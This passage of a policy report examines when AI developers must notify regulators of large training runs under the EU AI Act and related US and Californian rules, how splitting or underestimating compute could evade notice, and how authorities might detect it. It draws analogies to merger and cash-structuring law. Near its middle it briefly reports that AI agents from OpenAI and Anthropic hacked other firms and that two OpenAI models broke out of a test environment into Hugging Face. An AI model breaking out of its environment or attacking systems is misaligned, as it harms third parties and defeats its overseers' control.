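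*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much earlier report. Under its licensing system for advanced AI, modelled on aircraft certification, a developer would report its planned compute at the end of the first design phase. Because plans are still unsettled at that stage, the regulator would apply the threshold flexibly and could include a model slightly below it. Before training, the developer would have to give the exact number of operations, which the proposal assumes it can determine by then. Flexibility suits a regulator that decides case by case which projects to examine, but it suits a notification duty less well, because a company that risks a fine needs to be able to tell whether the duty applies to it.

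### An estimate just below the threshold

The Commission's 30% tolerance for error makes it harder to tell what a provider knows in advance. Suppose a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP before training. The true total could then lie anywhere between

0.7 × 9 × 10^24 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 1.3 × 10^24 × 9 = 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

The upper figure is well above the EU threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 leaves the same possibility open.

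Does this provider have to notify before it starts? If every total in the range is equally likely, the chance of passing the threshold is

(11.7 − 10) ÷ (11.7 − 6.3) ≈ 31%.

The Commission doesn't give a percentage for "reasonably likely", but it tells providers with an estimate below the threshold to keep monitoring, so a provider in that position probably doesn't have to notify yet. If estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, a model estimated to stay below the threshold is more likely than not to do so. A developer whose earlier runs all came out larger than expected can't rely on this, because its best judgement should take that experience into account.

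Monitoring should then reveal most mistakes. Suppose the provider expected to perform 10^23 operations a day for 90 days, but the model needs 30% more arithmetic than the formula predicted. If the chips run at the expected speed, the run will take 117 days. After ten days, the model will have processed 8.5% of its training text instead of 11%, and the provider can work out why. The provider would then have to notify the authority by day 24, well before the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 100. The error delays the notice until after training starts, but the authority still learns of the run three months before it ends.

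The 30% margin is a bigger problem if the provider never compares its estimate with its hardware records. The margin also applies to estimates made after training. A provider could finish a run of 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, calculate 9 × 10^24 from the size of the model and its data, and conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report. The model would have passed the threshold, but the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and a provider that had followed the guidelines could hardly be called negligent.

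### A decision just before the start

Suppose a developer makes its final decision on a Monday and starts training on Thursday. If it didn't know until Monday that the model would pass the threshold, the outer deadline for its notice falls on the eleventh day of training. By then, the model would have received about an eighth of its training in a 90-day run, but training on a very large cluster could already be over, as the running example showed.

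Article 52 doesn't require the developer to wait before starting training, unlike merger laws, which often forbid companies to complete a deal until a waiting period has passed. So the developer can give notice after training has begun and still meet the two-week limit.

The words "without delay" should shorten this considerably. By Monday the developer has the figures that the notice requires. It may need a day or two for lawyers to check the text, and longer if it wants to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It would struggle to justify holding a complete notice for 14 days. But the guidelines repeat the two-week limit without giving a shorter period for simple cases, so many companies will probably treat two weeks as the deadline.

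A last-minute decision is also less plausible for a large run than for a small one. Before a large run can start, the developer has to reserve thousands of chips, prepare trillions of tokens and test the training software. If it did all this for a model of known size, it probably knew the run's total compute weeks before the final decision, even though management could still have cancelled the run.

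### When a run is extended because it is going well

The developer in the running example might plan to stop at 4 trillion tokens, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. On day 70 the model is still improving steadily, and the developer decides to continue to 5 trillion. At a steady pace the run will pass 10^25 FLOP on day 75 and end on day 90. The two weeks run out on day 84, six days before the run ends.

If the developer really did decide on day 70, this is lawful under the Commission's reading. Its first estimate was below the threshold, and it notified once its expected compute changed. The difficult case is a developer that expected to extend the run all along. It would probably have left evidence:

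- It may have rented the chips for 90 days when the official plan needed only 72.
- It may have prepared 5 trillion tokens of text instead of 4.
- Developers often reduce the size of the weight adjustments towards the planned end of a run. Settings that delay this reduction until the fifth trillion suggest a longer plan.

None of this is conclusive, since a careful developer also rents extra computing time in case chips fail. But if the longer run was the developer's main scenario, it was reasonably likely from the beginning, and the developer should have notified the authorities before starting. If the extension was only a remote possibility, the developer has the stronger case under the text. Erben and colleagues want notices to include the longest planned duration, which would help here, but a developer below the threshold doesn't send a notice.

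If the run had been ten times larger, the American proposal would have served the authority less well, because Commerce would have learned of the extension on the next quarterly date, perhaps after the run had ended. In California, the developer would have become a frontier developer on day 70, when it first intended to use more than 10^26 operations.

### When the plan depends on early results

A developer may approve 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model and agree to continue to 2 × 10^25 if the model does well enough on a set of tests. It could then say it doesn't know whether training will pass the notification threshold, because it doesn't have the test results yet.

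When a developer will extend a training run only if the model passes certain tests, whether the longer run counts as planned should depend on the results the developer expects. If its scaling experiments predict that the model will easily pass, the longer run is reasonably likely and the developer should notify authorities before starting. If the project is a gamble that usually fails, the developer can wait. The best evidence would be the memo that sets out the condition, the developer's own forecast of the results, and its budget. A company that has already paid for the extension presumably expects to need it.

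A developer can't avoid the duty to notify simply by attaching a condition to its plan, because nearly every plan has one. Any company would stop a run that was clearly failing or whose cluster had been destroyed. If such conditions meant that a run wasn't planned, almost no developer would have to give notice in advance.

Under the American wording, a conditional programme with a budget and a timetable is most naturally read as a plan, whatever its chances of going ahead. Developers would therefore have had to give more notices than under the EU test, including some for runs that would probably never happen. But the proposal did not address this point explicitly, so developers could have disputed that reading. California's phrase "intends to use" is open to similar dispute once training has begun.

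### When a developer reserves computers but names no model

Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips for 180 days, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The chips can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, 12 times the EU threshold. The company says it hasn't decided which models to train.

Article 52 applies to a model, so renting computers doesn't by itself require a notice. The company might use the chips for hundreds of small experiments or to answer customers' questions. But to stay under 10^25 FLOP, it would have to train its largest model with less than about 8% of this capacity. If its internal papers describe a successor to its current flagship, it can't avoid the duty to notify by leaving the successor unnamed. At this point, a developer may not know the model's exact size, but it may well know that the total training compute will exceed the threshold.

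The contract, the network between the chips and the purchase of training data would help show what the company intended. A fast network connecting all 20,000 chips suggests large training runs, because small experiments don't need one. But without evidence of a particular model, the text favours the company, and the Commission would have to wait until the company made an estimate.

The American proposal separately required companies to report computing clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A company with 20,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second, would not have had to report its cluster, because the total of 2 × 10^19 is a fifth of the threshold. In California, a company has no duties for a future model until it starts training that model.

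### When training never really stops

Erben and colleagues expect that some providers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model instead of training it in separate runs. Compute then builds up gradually, and there may be no moment when anyone commits to passing the threshold. Large-scale post-training causes a related difficulty by shortening the time between a developer's decision and the finished model. A developer that reuses an existing architecture can skip the design stage and perhaps many of the experiments.

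A model that has already used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and receives another 5 × 10^23 every month will reach the EU threshold in eight months. The Commission's lifecycle rule clearly counts all of this compute, but when the provider knows it will reach the threshold depends on how it approves training. If it has approved a year of further training, it knows now. If it approves each month separately, it can say every month that it has planned only one more and that the threshold is still some way off.

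The Commission asks providers to monitor "expected" compute. A provider that has made steady updates for a year and has no plan to stop should expect them to continue, and its hiring, cloud contract and promises to customers would probably show that it does. The text therefore favours notice well before the last monthly approval, but it doesn't indicate how far ahead a provider must look. Even a model that gained only 10^23 FLOP a month would pass the threshold after 40 months, and the Commission can't want notice that far ahead.

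Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider notify when it commits to a training regime that it expects to pass the threshold "within a defined time-frame". The American proposal's six-month horizon is one such time-frame. A developer that expected to pass the threshold in eight months could leave this out of today's notice and include it in the next quarterly one, five months before passing the threshold. That assumes the six months apply to the moment of passing the threshold, which isn't certain, because the proposal was written for a run that a company "conducts" as a whole. California has no time horizon, so a developer that has begun training and intends to continue past 10^26 operations is already covered, however long it expects to take.

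### What developers can say against early notice

Developers have good reasons to resist having to notify authorities as soon as they start planning a run. During infrastructure planning they may not have chosen an architecture, and they run the experiments that follow partly to learn which ideas to abandon. A company that reported every idea would send notices for models it never trained, and the authority would then have to find out which plans the company was still pursuing.

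Comments on the American proposal raised some of these concerns. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, said the definition of a training run was unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies wouldn't have to report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the burden of quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. If Commerce had agreed to that but kept the six-month horizon, a notice each April would have covered plans only until October. A company could have decided on a run in May, trained from November to January, and not reported it until the following April.

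Erben and colleagues concede that an early notice also reveals little about risk. They add that a provider would struggle at that stage to show that its model poses no systemic risk, though it could compare the design with existing models.

How much this matters depends on what the authority wants to do. Erben and colleagues use the example of an authority that needs four weeks to prepare an evaluation of the finished model. A notice on the first day of a three-month run leaves plenty of time for that. If the authority wants to inspect the developer's security first, it needs the notice before training starts.

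In the EU, a developer risks fairly little by notifying the Commission too early. The Commission applies the safety duties from the moment the model meets the condition, so a provider that notifies and then cancels the run shouldn't take them on. The Commission must also keep trade secrets confidential. But the developer still has to trust the Commission with its plans, and the guidelines contain no instructions for withdrawing a notice when those plans change.

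Erben and colleagues would deal with the lack of information by asking the provider for three notices: a short one when it commits resources, a detailed one when training ends, and another when the model is final. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, also asked Commerce to require more than a list of plans. It wanted an up-to-date overview of safety and security practices in each quarterly report, and disclosure within a week when a system behaved unexpectedly.

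## Has any developer avoided notice, and could an authority find out?

There are no known cases of a developer failing to notify an authority about a training run, disputing its compute figure with one, or designing a model to stay below a threshold. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because most developers keep their training compute secret. An authority could probably find a very large run on rented computers if the compute providers shared their records. It would have more trouble finding a run only slightly above the threshold, or one on a company's own computers.

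### Why so little is known

Developers have had little time to break the rules. The American proposal never took effect, the EU duty has applied only since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine providers for four months.

An outsider who wanted to spot a missing notice would also need to know how much compute the model took. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training methods and compute. Researchers can estimate the figures for other companies, but an estimate that might be off by a factor of two can't distinguish 9 × 10^24 FLOP from 1.2 × 10^25.

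The Commission's public list of models with systemic risk doesn't show whether a provider avoided notice either. If a model isn't on the list, it may be below the threshold, the Commission may have accepted the provider's arguments that it poses no systemic risk, or the provider may not have notified the Commission. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish the date of a notice, so readers can't tell from the list whether a provider notified it before training or long afterwards.

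It is even harder to show that a developer designed a model to stay below the threshold, rather than running out of money or good data. Only the developer's internal documents would show its motive, and the Commission has little reason to ask for them.

The Commission can learn more than the public can. Erben and colleagues point out that every provider of a general-purpose model must document the compute, training time and energy it used. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation even for a model supposedly below the threshold.

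### What a developer would gain and lose

Notifying is almost no burden for a provider, and the run doesn't have to wait for a reply. By not notifying, a provider would mainly avoid the safety duties that follow classification. It would still have to produce the technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists for every provider. A provider might also want to hide its plans from the Commission, or keep competitors from learning its new model's size from the public list.

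The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If the extra duties would cost such a company €3 million, it would save money on average by keeping quiet as long as the chance of detection was below 20%, even if it expected the maximum fine when caught. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, and the same saving would be worth the risk only if the chance of detection was below 0.5%. Fines therefore deter large companies fairly well even when detection is unlikely, but they deter smaller ones only if the Commission has a real chance of finding out.

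A provider could lose more than the fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that since 2 August the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. For a company with many European customers, that could cost far more than 3% of turnover. If the company had hidden a training run, customers and governments would also have reason to doubt its other statements, such as those about security.

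Notifying also has a procedural advantage for a company that believes its model is harmless. A provider that notifies can contest the classification in the same filing, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* notes, but one whose model the Commission designates has to wait six months to contest it.

The leading developers would have little reason not to notify. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP exceeds the EU threshold by a factor of 100, and its developer wants customers to know how capable it is. Companies just above the threshold have the most to gain from not notifying, because they could avoid the duties by slightly underestimating their training compute, and the error would be hard to disprove.

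*GPAI Consultation*, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe's reply to the Commission, raised the related objection that training compute is costly for authorities and courts to determine, and that a compute threshold gives companies an incentive to avoid regulation while their models remain capable of causing harm. The institute was arguing for removing compute entirely from the definition of a general-purpose model. Its point about cost is sound for models near the threshold, but an authority doesn't need a precise measurement to see that a model is a hundred times over it.

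### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

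Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the requests to the news site Euractiv two days later. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said some developers of the most advanced models were among them. The Commission left out others it had already been in close contact with. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also reported requests to dozens of companies after a series of incidents.

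None of the reported questions concerned training compute or missing notices. The AI Office must already have decided which providers had models with systemic risk, since only they got the additional questions. A company that had failed to give a required notice might therefore have received only the general questions. Mätzler takes the requests to mean that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. The Office could go further and ask every provider how much compute it used to train its largest model. A company would then have to give a false answer to hide a run.

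Providers have to answer the Commission's requests. According to Euractiv, if a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the provider if it ignores that too.

The next known inquiry, which Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), also concerned something other than a failure to notify. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) identifies the companies under inquiry as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other firms, and reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies.

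One of these incidents shows how much an authority depends on what developers disclose. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Euractiv, however, links to its own earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts may be true if the blog post came before the notification. A training run attracts far less attention than a break-in because it has no victim who might complain.

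The AI Office also has few people to look for missing notices. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A team that small can read a few dozen notices and compare some numbers, but it couldn't inspect thousands of computing jobs.

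### Checking a declared figure

If a provider has declared its compute, an authority can compare an estimate based on the model's size and data with one based on the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training software achieves. The 4,000 chips in the running example each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is 40% utilisation if their peak speed is 10^15.

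Erben and colleagues report that utilisation in language model training is usually between 20% and 60%. An authority that knew only the chips and the dates could therefore estimate only that this run used between 6 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with the EU threshold in the middle of that range. It would need the utilisation records to narrow the estimate.

Honest estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that the provider isn't complying. For differences in between, the authority would have to ask for the details behind each estimate. This check is good at catching a provider that reports a twentieth of its compute, but it can't reliably catch one that reports four fifths.

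Energy use provides a third estimate. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, then 4,000 chips running for 87 days use about 11.7 million kilowatt-hours. A developer that had declared a run half as long would find it hard to explain that much energy use.

All these comparisons are weak if every number comes from the provider, because a provider could submit false figures that agree with one another. Evidence from another company is more helpful, such as a compute provider's bills, which show how many chips a customer had and for how long. The bills give only an upper limit on the customer's training compute, but if that limit is far below the threshold, the authority can stop looking.

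It isn't clear that the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such records from compute providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help too. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their compute providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. An honest developer would have little reason to refuse, so the Commission might look first at those that do.

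### Finding a run on rented computers

If nobody has declared a run, the authority doesn't know whom to ask. One answer is to require compute providers to identify any customer that rents more than a certain amount of computing power, much as banks must identify theirs. Erben and colleagues would have providers also identify the customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and purpose. The owners matter because affiliates might otherwise look like unrelated customers.

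Knowing the customers isn't enough if one of them divides a run between several accounts or compute providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to put the pieces back together:

1. Each compute provider identifies its customers and records how many machines a workload uses, for how long, and how fast the connections between them are. It doesn't need to look at the customer's code or data.
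2. It flags any workload that could be part of a large training run. The line for total compute is well below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.
3. Somebody with access to all the records adds up each customer's flagged workloads, both those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough, an inspector takes a closer look.

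In the earlier example of three consecutive runs of 4 × 10^25 operations, each run is below the American threshold of 10^26 but 40 times the threshold for flagging. The runs total 1.2 × 10^26, so the customer would be due for an inspection even if it had used three different compute providers.

The speed test deals with customers that train slowly. Seferis and Fist assume that no developer wants to spend more than about 18 months on a training run, and that most runs take around 100 days. They would set the threshold so low that a frontier model trained below it would take at least three or four years. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 10^18 operations per second, a hundredth of the cluster threshold in the 2024 American proposal. A developer could still train below this speed, but its model would be out of date when it was finished.

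They also argue that disguising a workload doesn't help much. A customer can add other activity to make training look like something else, but this doesn't reduce the computation the training needs.

The method could give an authority some advance warning. Customers have to reserve large amounts of hardware in advance, and the calculation includes workloads they have submitted but not yet started.

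All of this rests on assumptions. Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real workloads, and they note that the public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. They assume that fewer than ten compute providers can host such training, and that these companies will report large workloads to each other or to a central body. The first assumption is plausible because the hardware is so expensive, and the method doesn't depend on the exact number. The second is harder to meet. Compute providers already collect most of the data, but Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. If one large provider stayed out, every customer's total would be incomplete.

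Seferis and Fist may also worry too little about false alarms. A company that runs 100 unrelated experiments of 10^24 operations each reaches a total of 10^26, although none of its models comes near the threshold. A busy chatbot service could exceed the speed line without training anything. They think a few unnecessary inspections are acceptable, since so few companies can afford frontier training. This is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26. With the EU's threshold of 10^25, the same ratio would set the flagging line at 10^23, the level at which the Commission begins to consider a model general-purpose, and many more companies would be affected.

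The calculation can only show which customers to investigate. An inspector would still have to find out whether the flagged workloads trained the same model, for example by checking whether one started from another's checkpoint. Narrowing down the customers would be a great help to an authority with a few dozen staff.

### Clusters, surprising results and whistleblowers

An authority can also keep a register of large clusters and their owners, which would show who could carry out a large run but not whether anyone has. Some of the information is public because companies like to announce their purchases. Meta, for instance, said it was buying 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Chip sellers could disclose large sales, and satellite images or electricity use might reveal clusters that nobody has reported. Erben and colleagues would keep such monitoring as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent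 fraud, because it is intrusive.

An authority may also be able to estimate a finished model's training compute from its test scores, since models generally do better on tests as training compute increases. If a model performed far better than others with the same declared compute, the authority would ask why.

There are many innocent explanations, though. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could use 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 a year earlier. Distillation can also produce a strong model with little compute of its own. The comparison works only if the authority knows the true compute of the other models, which their developers may not have disclosed. The authority also needs a finished model to test, so it could discover a missing notice this way only after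 the training run.

Whistleblowers can help earlier, because employees may know about a run before it starts. They also know what the company's managers expected. Those expectations usually determine whether a run counted as planned, and data about chips can't reveal them. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the authority consider whether staff at developers and compute providers need further protection. Compute providers' employees may notice that a customer's account of its work doesn't match how it uses the machines.

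The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, as 高 reports. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public and for companies that build on general-purpose models. It is uncertain whether employees will use the confidential channel. The few people who know a run's total compute may be easy to identify, and an engineer in California may doubt that European law will protect them from an American employer.

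### When the developer owns the computers

Most of these checks are weaker when the developer and the compute provider are the same company or closely linked. Seferis and Fist rely on compute providers to report their customers, but a developer with its own cluster has no outside company to identify it, bill it or report its workloads. Google both develops models and rents out computers. The AI company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis by July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues.

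A cluster of that size would need three and a half days for the running example, which is less than 1% of a year. An authority watching the electricity supply would see a busy data centre before, during and after the run, so it could not tell from the supply when the run took place.

An authority would have a better chance of detecting a much larger run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the same cluster for about 290 days, and the company would find it difficult to explain what else it had been doing with the cluster. Few companies own such clusters, and they are well known. The Commission has probably classified at least one model from most of them, and can ask them about other models.

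For these companies, the most useful evidence comes from their own employees and from outsiders they don't control, such as chip sellers, electricity suppliers and independent auditors. In future, chips might also keep tamper-resistant records of the computations they run. Erben and colleagues say the technology for a complete system isn't available yet and would need a worldwide effort by governments and chipmakers. Seferis and Fist cite a more hopeful estimate, that the necessary techniques exist and would take two to four years to build into AI chips.

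### Training spread over many small sites

Advances in distributed training may allow developers to train large models across many small sites instead of one large data centre, which would make a run harder to detect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Chip tracking and forensic accounting seem the most promising, because a developer must buy or rent the same number of chips wherever it puts them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that detection will be difficult unless cloud companies share information, which Seferis and Fist's method also requires.

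In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers stronger measures. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that wasn't enough, they could monitor smaller clusters too, though this would be more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but a skilled developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for hidden operations.

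Sources disagree about how long such measures would work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. But according to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Barnett is concerned with a much more demanding task, which is helping governments prohibit dangerous training and verify that their rivals have stopped too, and accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not suit rules based on companies' own reports. A notification duty can still work if an authority misses some runs, so it would probably be more sensible to start with records of chip sales and a safe reporting channel for employees than with monitoring internet traffic.

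## How have other notification laws dealt with splitting and avoidance?

Older notification laws deal with splitting in two ways. Some automatically count linked steps as one, whatever the reason for separating them. Others forbid splitting done to avoid a report. Automatic rules are easier to apply because nobody has to prove a motive, but they cover only the links that the drafters thought of. Rules about purpose can cover new schemes, but American authorities have rarely enforced the one for mergers, and they used the one for cash mostly against people whose money was legal.

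| Regime | What sets off the duty | What counts together | Does motive matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | Mainly the deal's value, above $133.9 million in 2026 | Steps that amount to one deal in substance | Yes |
| EU mergers | The companies' turnover | Deals between the same parties within two years | No |
| US cash reports | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | Transactions the bank knows are by or for one person that day | Only for the customer's offence |
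| EU environmental assessment | A project's type, size and likely effects | Parts of one project, and combined effects of several | No |
| French employment law | 50 employees | Staff of companies that form one economic and social unit | No |

### American mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large acquisition. Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* explains that the parties must then usually wait 30 days before closing the deal. A merger is hard to undo, so the wait lets the agencies object before the companies combine.

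A buyer could try to stay below the notification threshold by splitting one purchase into several. Under the FTC's Rule 801.90, officials must therefore disregard any transaction or device that the parties use to avoid the duty to notify, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In an example from the FTC's *§ 801.90* (2010), the buyer and seller of a chain of twenty hardware stores sign five contracts for four stores each, at $12 million a contract, and complete them on five successive days. Each contract is far below the example's $50 million threshold, but the buyer ends up with a $60 million chain, so the parties must notify. A developer that trained one model in three consecutive runs would be doing something very similar.

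In the 1980s, an investor whose stake in a company crossed $15 million had to tell the company, which made it hard to build a larger stake quietly. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes how some investors had an investment bank buy the extra shares, with options to transfer them to the investor later. On paper the investor and the bank were separate, so nobody added their holdings together. The government argued that the bank was acting as the investor's agent, and in 1988 it obtained settlements that included $750,000 from Donald Trump. The British construction group Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in an American company, then used a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. It paid $760,000 in 1992.

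Canon and Toshiba used a scheme that only delayed their merger notification. Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical equipment business by the end of March 2016, before a merger review could finish. Canon paid $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options to acquire the business, while a company created for the deal bought the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon exercised its options that December, after regulators cleared the deal. By then it had been exposed to the business's risks and rewards for nine months. FTC staff later said that it makes no difference whether a scheme avoids a filing or delays it.

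Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each, according to the FTC's *Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million* (2019). Each payment was about 0.04% of the deal's price, which can't have been much of a deterrent to a company that needed the money urgently. The European Commission fined Canon €28 million in 2019 for partly carrying out the same acquisition before notifying the Commission and getting its approval.

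Rule 801.90 permits some deliberate avoidance. According to HSF Kramer, parties may price a deal just below the threshold, even expressly to avoid filing, because the buyer really is buying less than the threshold amount. A developer that trains on 4 trillion tokens instead of 5 is in a similar position. A buyer may also acquire shares up to the threshold, stop, file, and pay for the rest only after clearance.

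Whether an arrangement is lawful is harder to judge when it might change later. Suppose two companies each own 49% of a new company and an outsider owns 2%. With no majority owner, the new company may be too small to have to notify when it buys a business. HSF Kramer thinks this is lawful if the outsider is a permanent owner, but not if the two companies have already agreed to take over the 2% later.

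After the Canon case, FTC staff proposed a simpler test. A structure fails if the benefit that motivated it comes from avoiding or delaying the filing, so one that saves tax for reasons unrelated to filing passes. But if the test is taken literally, a price set just below the threshold would also fail. FTC staff have also withdrawn their 2003 advice that special dividends could never be avoidance devices, so a company can't safely rely on a scheme just because officials once tolerated it.

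There is a current dispute about deals that fall outside the law's definitions. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired many of its key staff. The companies didn't file, because the FTC's merger office has long held that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset under the HSR rules, and neither is hiring people. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that the deal might be a device for avoidance. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, partly because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. Distillation poses a similar problem for the EU's compute threshold, because a developer can get much of a teacher model's value without reusing its weights.

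HSF Kramer calls enforcement of the rule sporadic and names five cases between 1988 and 2019, all clear violations. There may be so few cases because lawyers advise clients against such schemes or because the agencies miss most of them, and the cases alone can't show which.

### What happened when the American threshold rose

There is better evidence on how companies respond when they no longer have to notify. An amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum threshold for notification from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. A company buying a competitor for $30 million would have had to notify in 2000 but not in 2002.

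*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change to measure the effect of notification. It compared growth in newly exempt deals with growth over the same period in deals whose treatment stayed the same, a method called difference-in-differences. An economy that made all mergers more attractive should increase both groups, so if only the newly exempt group grows, the exemption is the likelier cause.

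Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. This suggests that the old notification duty had deterred mergers without the agencies having to challenge them, a benefit that can't be measured by counting blocked deals.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, points out that an increase in mergers between competitors doesn't by itself show harm to competition. A later study, *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, offers a hint of such harm. It found that when a merger stayed below the notification threshold, the shares of both the buyer and its competitors did better than in other mergers, after adjusting for wider market movements. Competitors would gain if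 the merger let the whole industry raise prices. But investors might also have bid up the competitors' shares because they expected someone to buy those companies next.

The result probably applies only weakly to training runs. A merger notice starts a waiting period and may lead to a lawsuit that stops the deal. A notice under the EU AI Act doesn't start a waiting period, so any deterrent would come mainly from the safety duties that follow classification.

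### Linked deals in the EU

The EU's Merger Regulation requires companies to notify the European Commission of mergers above certain turnover thresholds and to wait for approval. Article 5(2) deals with splitting through a fixed rule. If the same parties carry out two or more acquisitions within two years, the Commission treats them as one merger that arises on the date of the last.

Suppose a company with €20 billion in turnover buys two divisions from the same seller, 18 months apart, and each division has €150 million in EU turnover. One of the main tests requires at least two of the companies involved to have EU turnover above €250 million. Neither division exceeds that alone, but together they have €300 million. If the other conditions are met, the buyer has to notify both purchases when it makes the second, even though it already owns the first division.

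The Commission doesn't need to find out why the buyer split the purchase, and a buyer can work out in advance whether the rule will apply. But a buyer can also work out how to avoid the rule, by waiting until the two years are over or buying from two different sellers. These gaps may not matter very much, since waiting two years for half of a business is expensive. The rule also catches buyers who weren't planning a second purchase when they made the first.

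### Cash deposits and the proof of intention

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The customer doesn't file anything, but can prevent a report by splitting the cash into smaller transactions. Before 1986 no law explicitly prohibited this, and appeals courts disagreed about whether general laws on concealment covered it.

Congress made such "structuring" a crime in 1986, and the Treasury told banks to add transactions together in 1987. Under the current rule, set out in the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank counts several transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation*, guidance from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of somebody who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and $6,000 into an employer's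 account later that day. The bank must report the $11,000 if it knows the same person made both deposits.

A customer who deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday stays below this limit on both days. The criminal offence can still cover these deposits because it has no time window, but it applies only if the customer split the money to evade the report. This report calls such splitting avoidance, and Congress made it a separate offence. Banks must also report suspicious patterns of this kind, so splitting deposits to avoid one report may lead the bank to file another.

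In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court considered how much a prosecutor has to prove about the state of mind of a customer who splits a transaction to avoid a report. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler, owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, and lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. There he bought cheques for $9,500 each, which he used to pay off $76,000 of the debt. He admitted that he wanted to prevent the banks' reports, but said he hadn't known that splitting the money was itself illegal.

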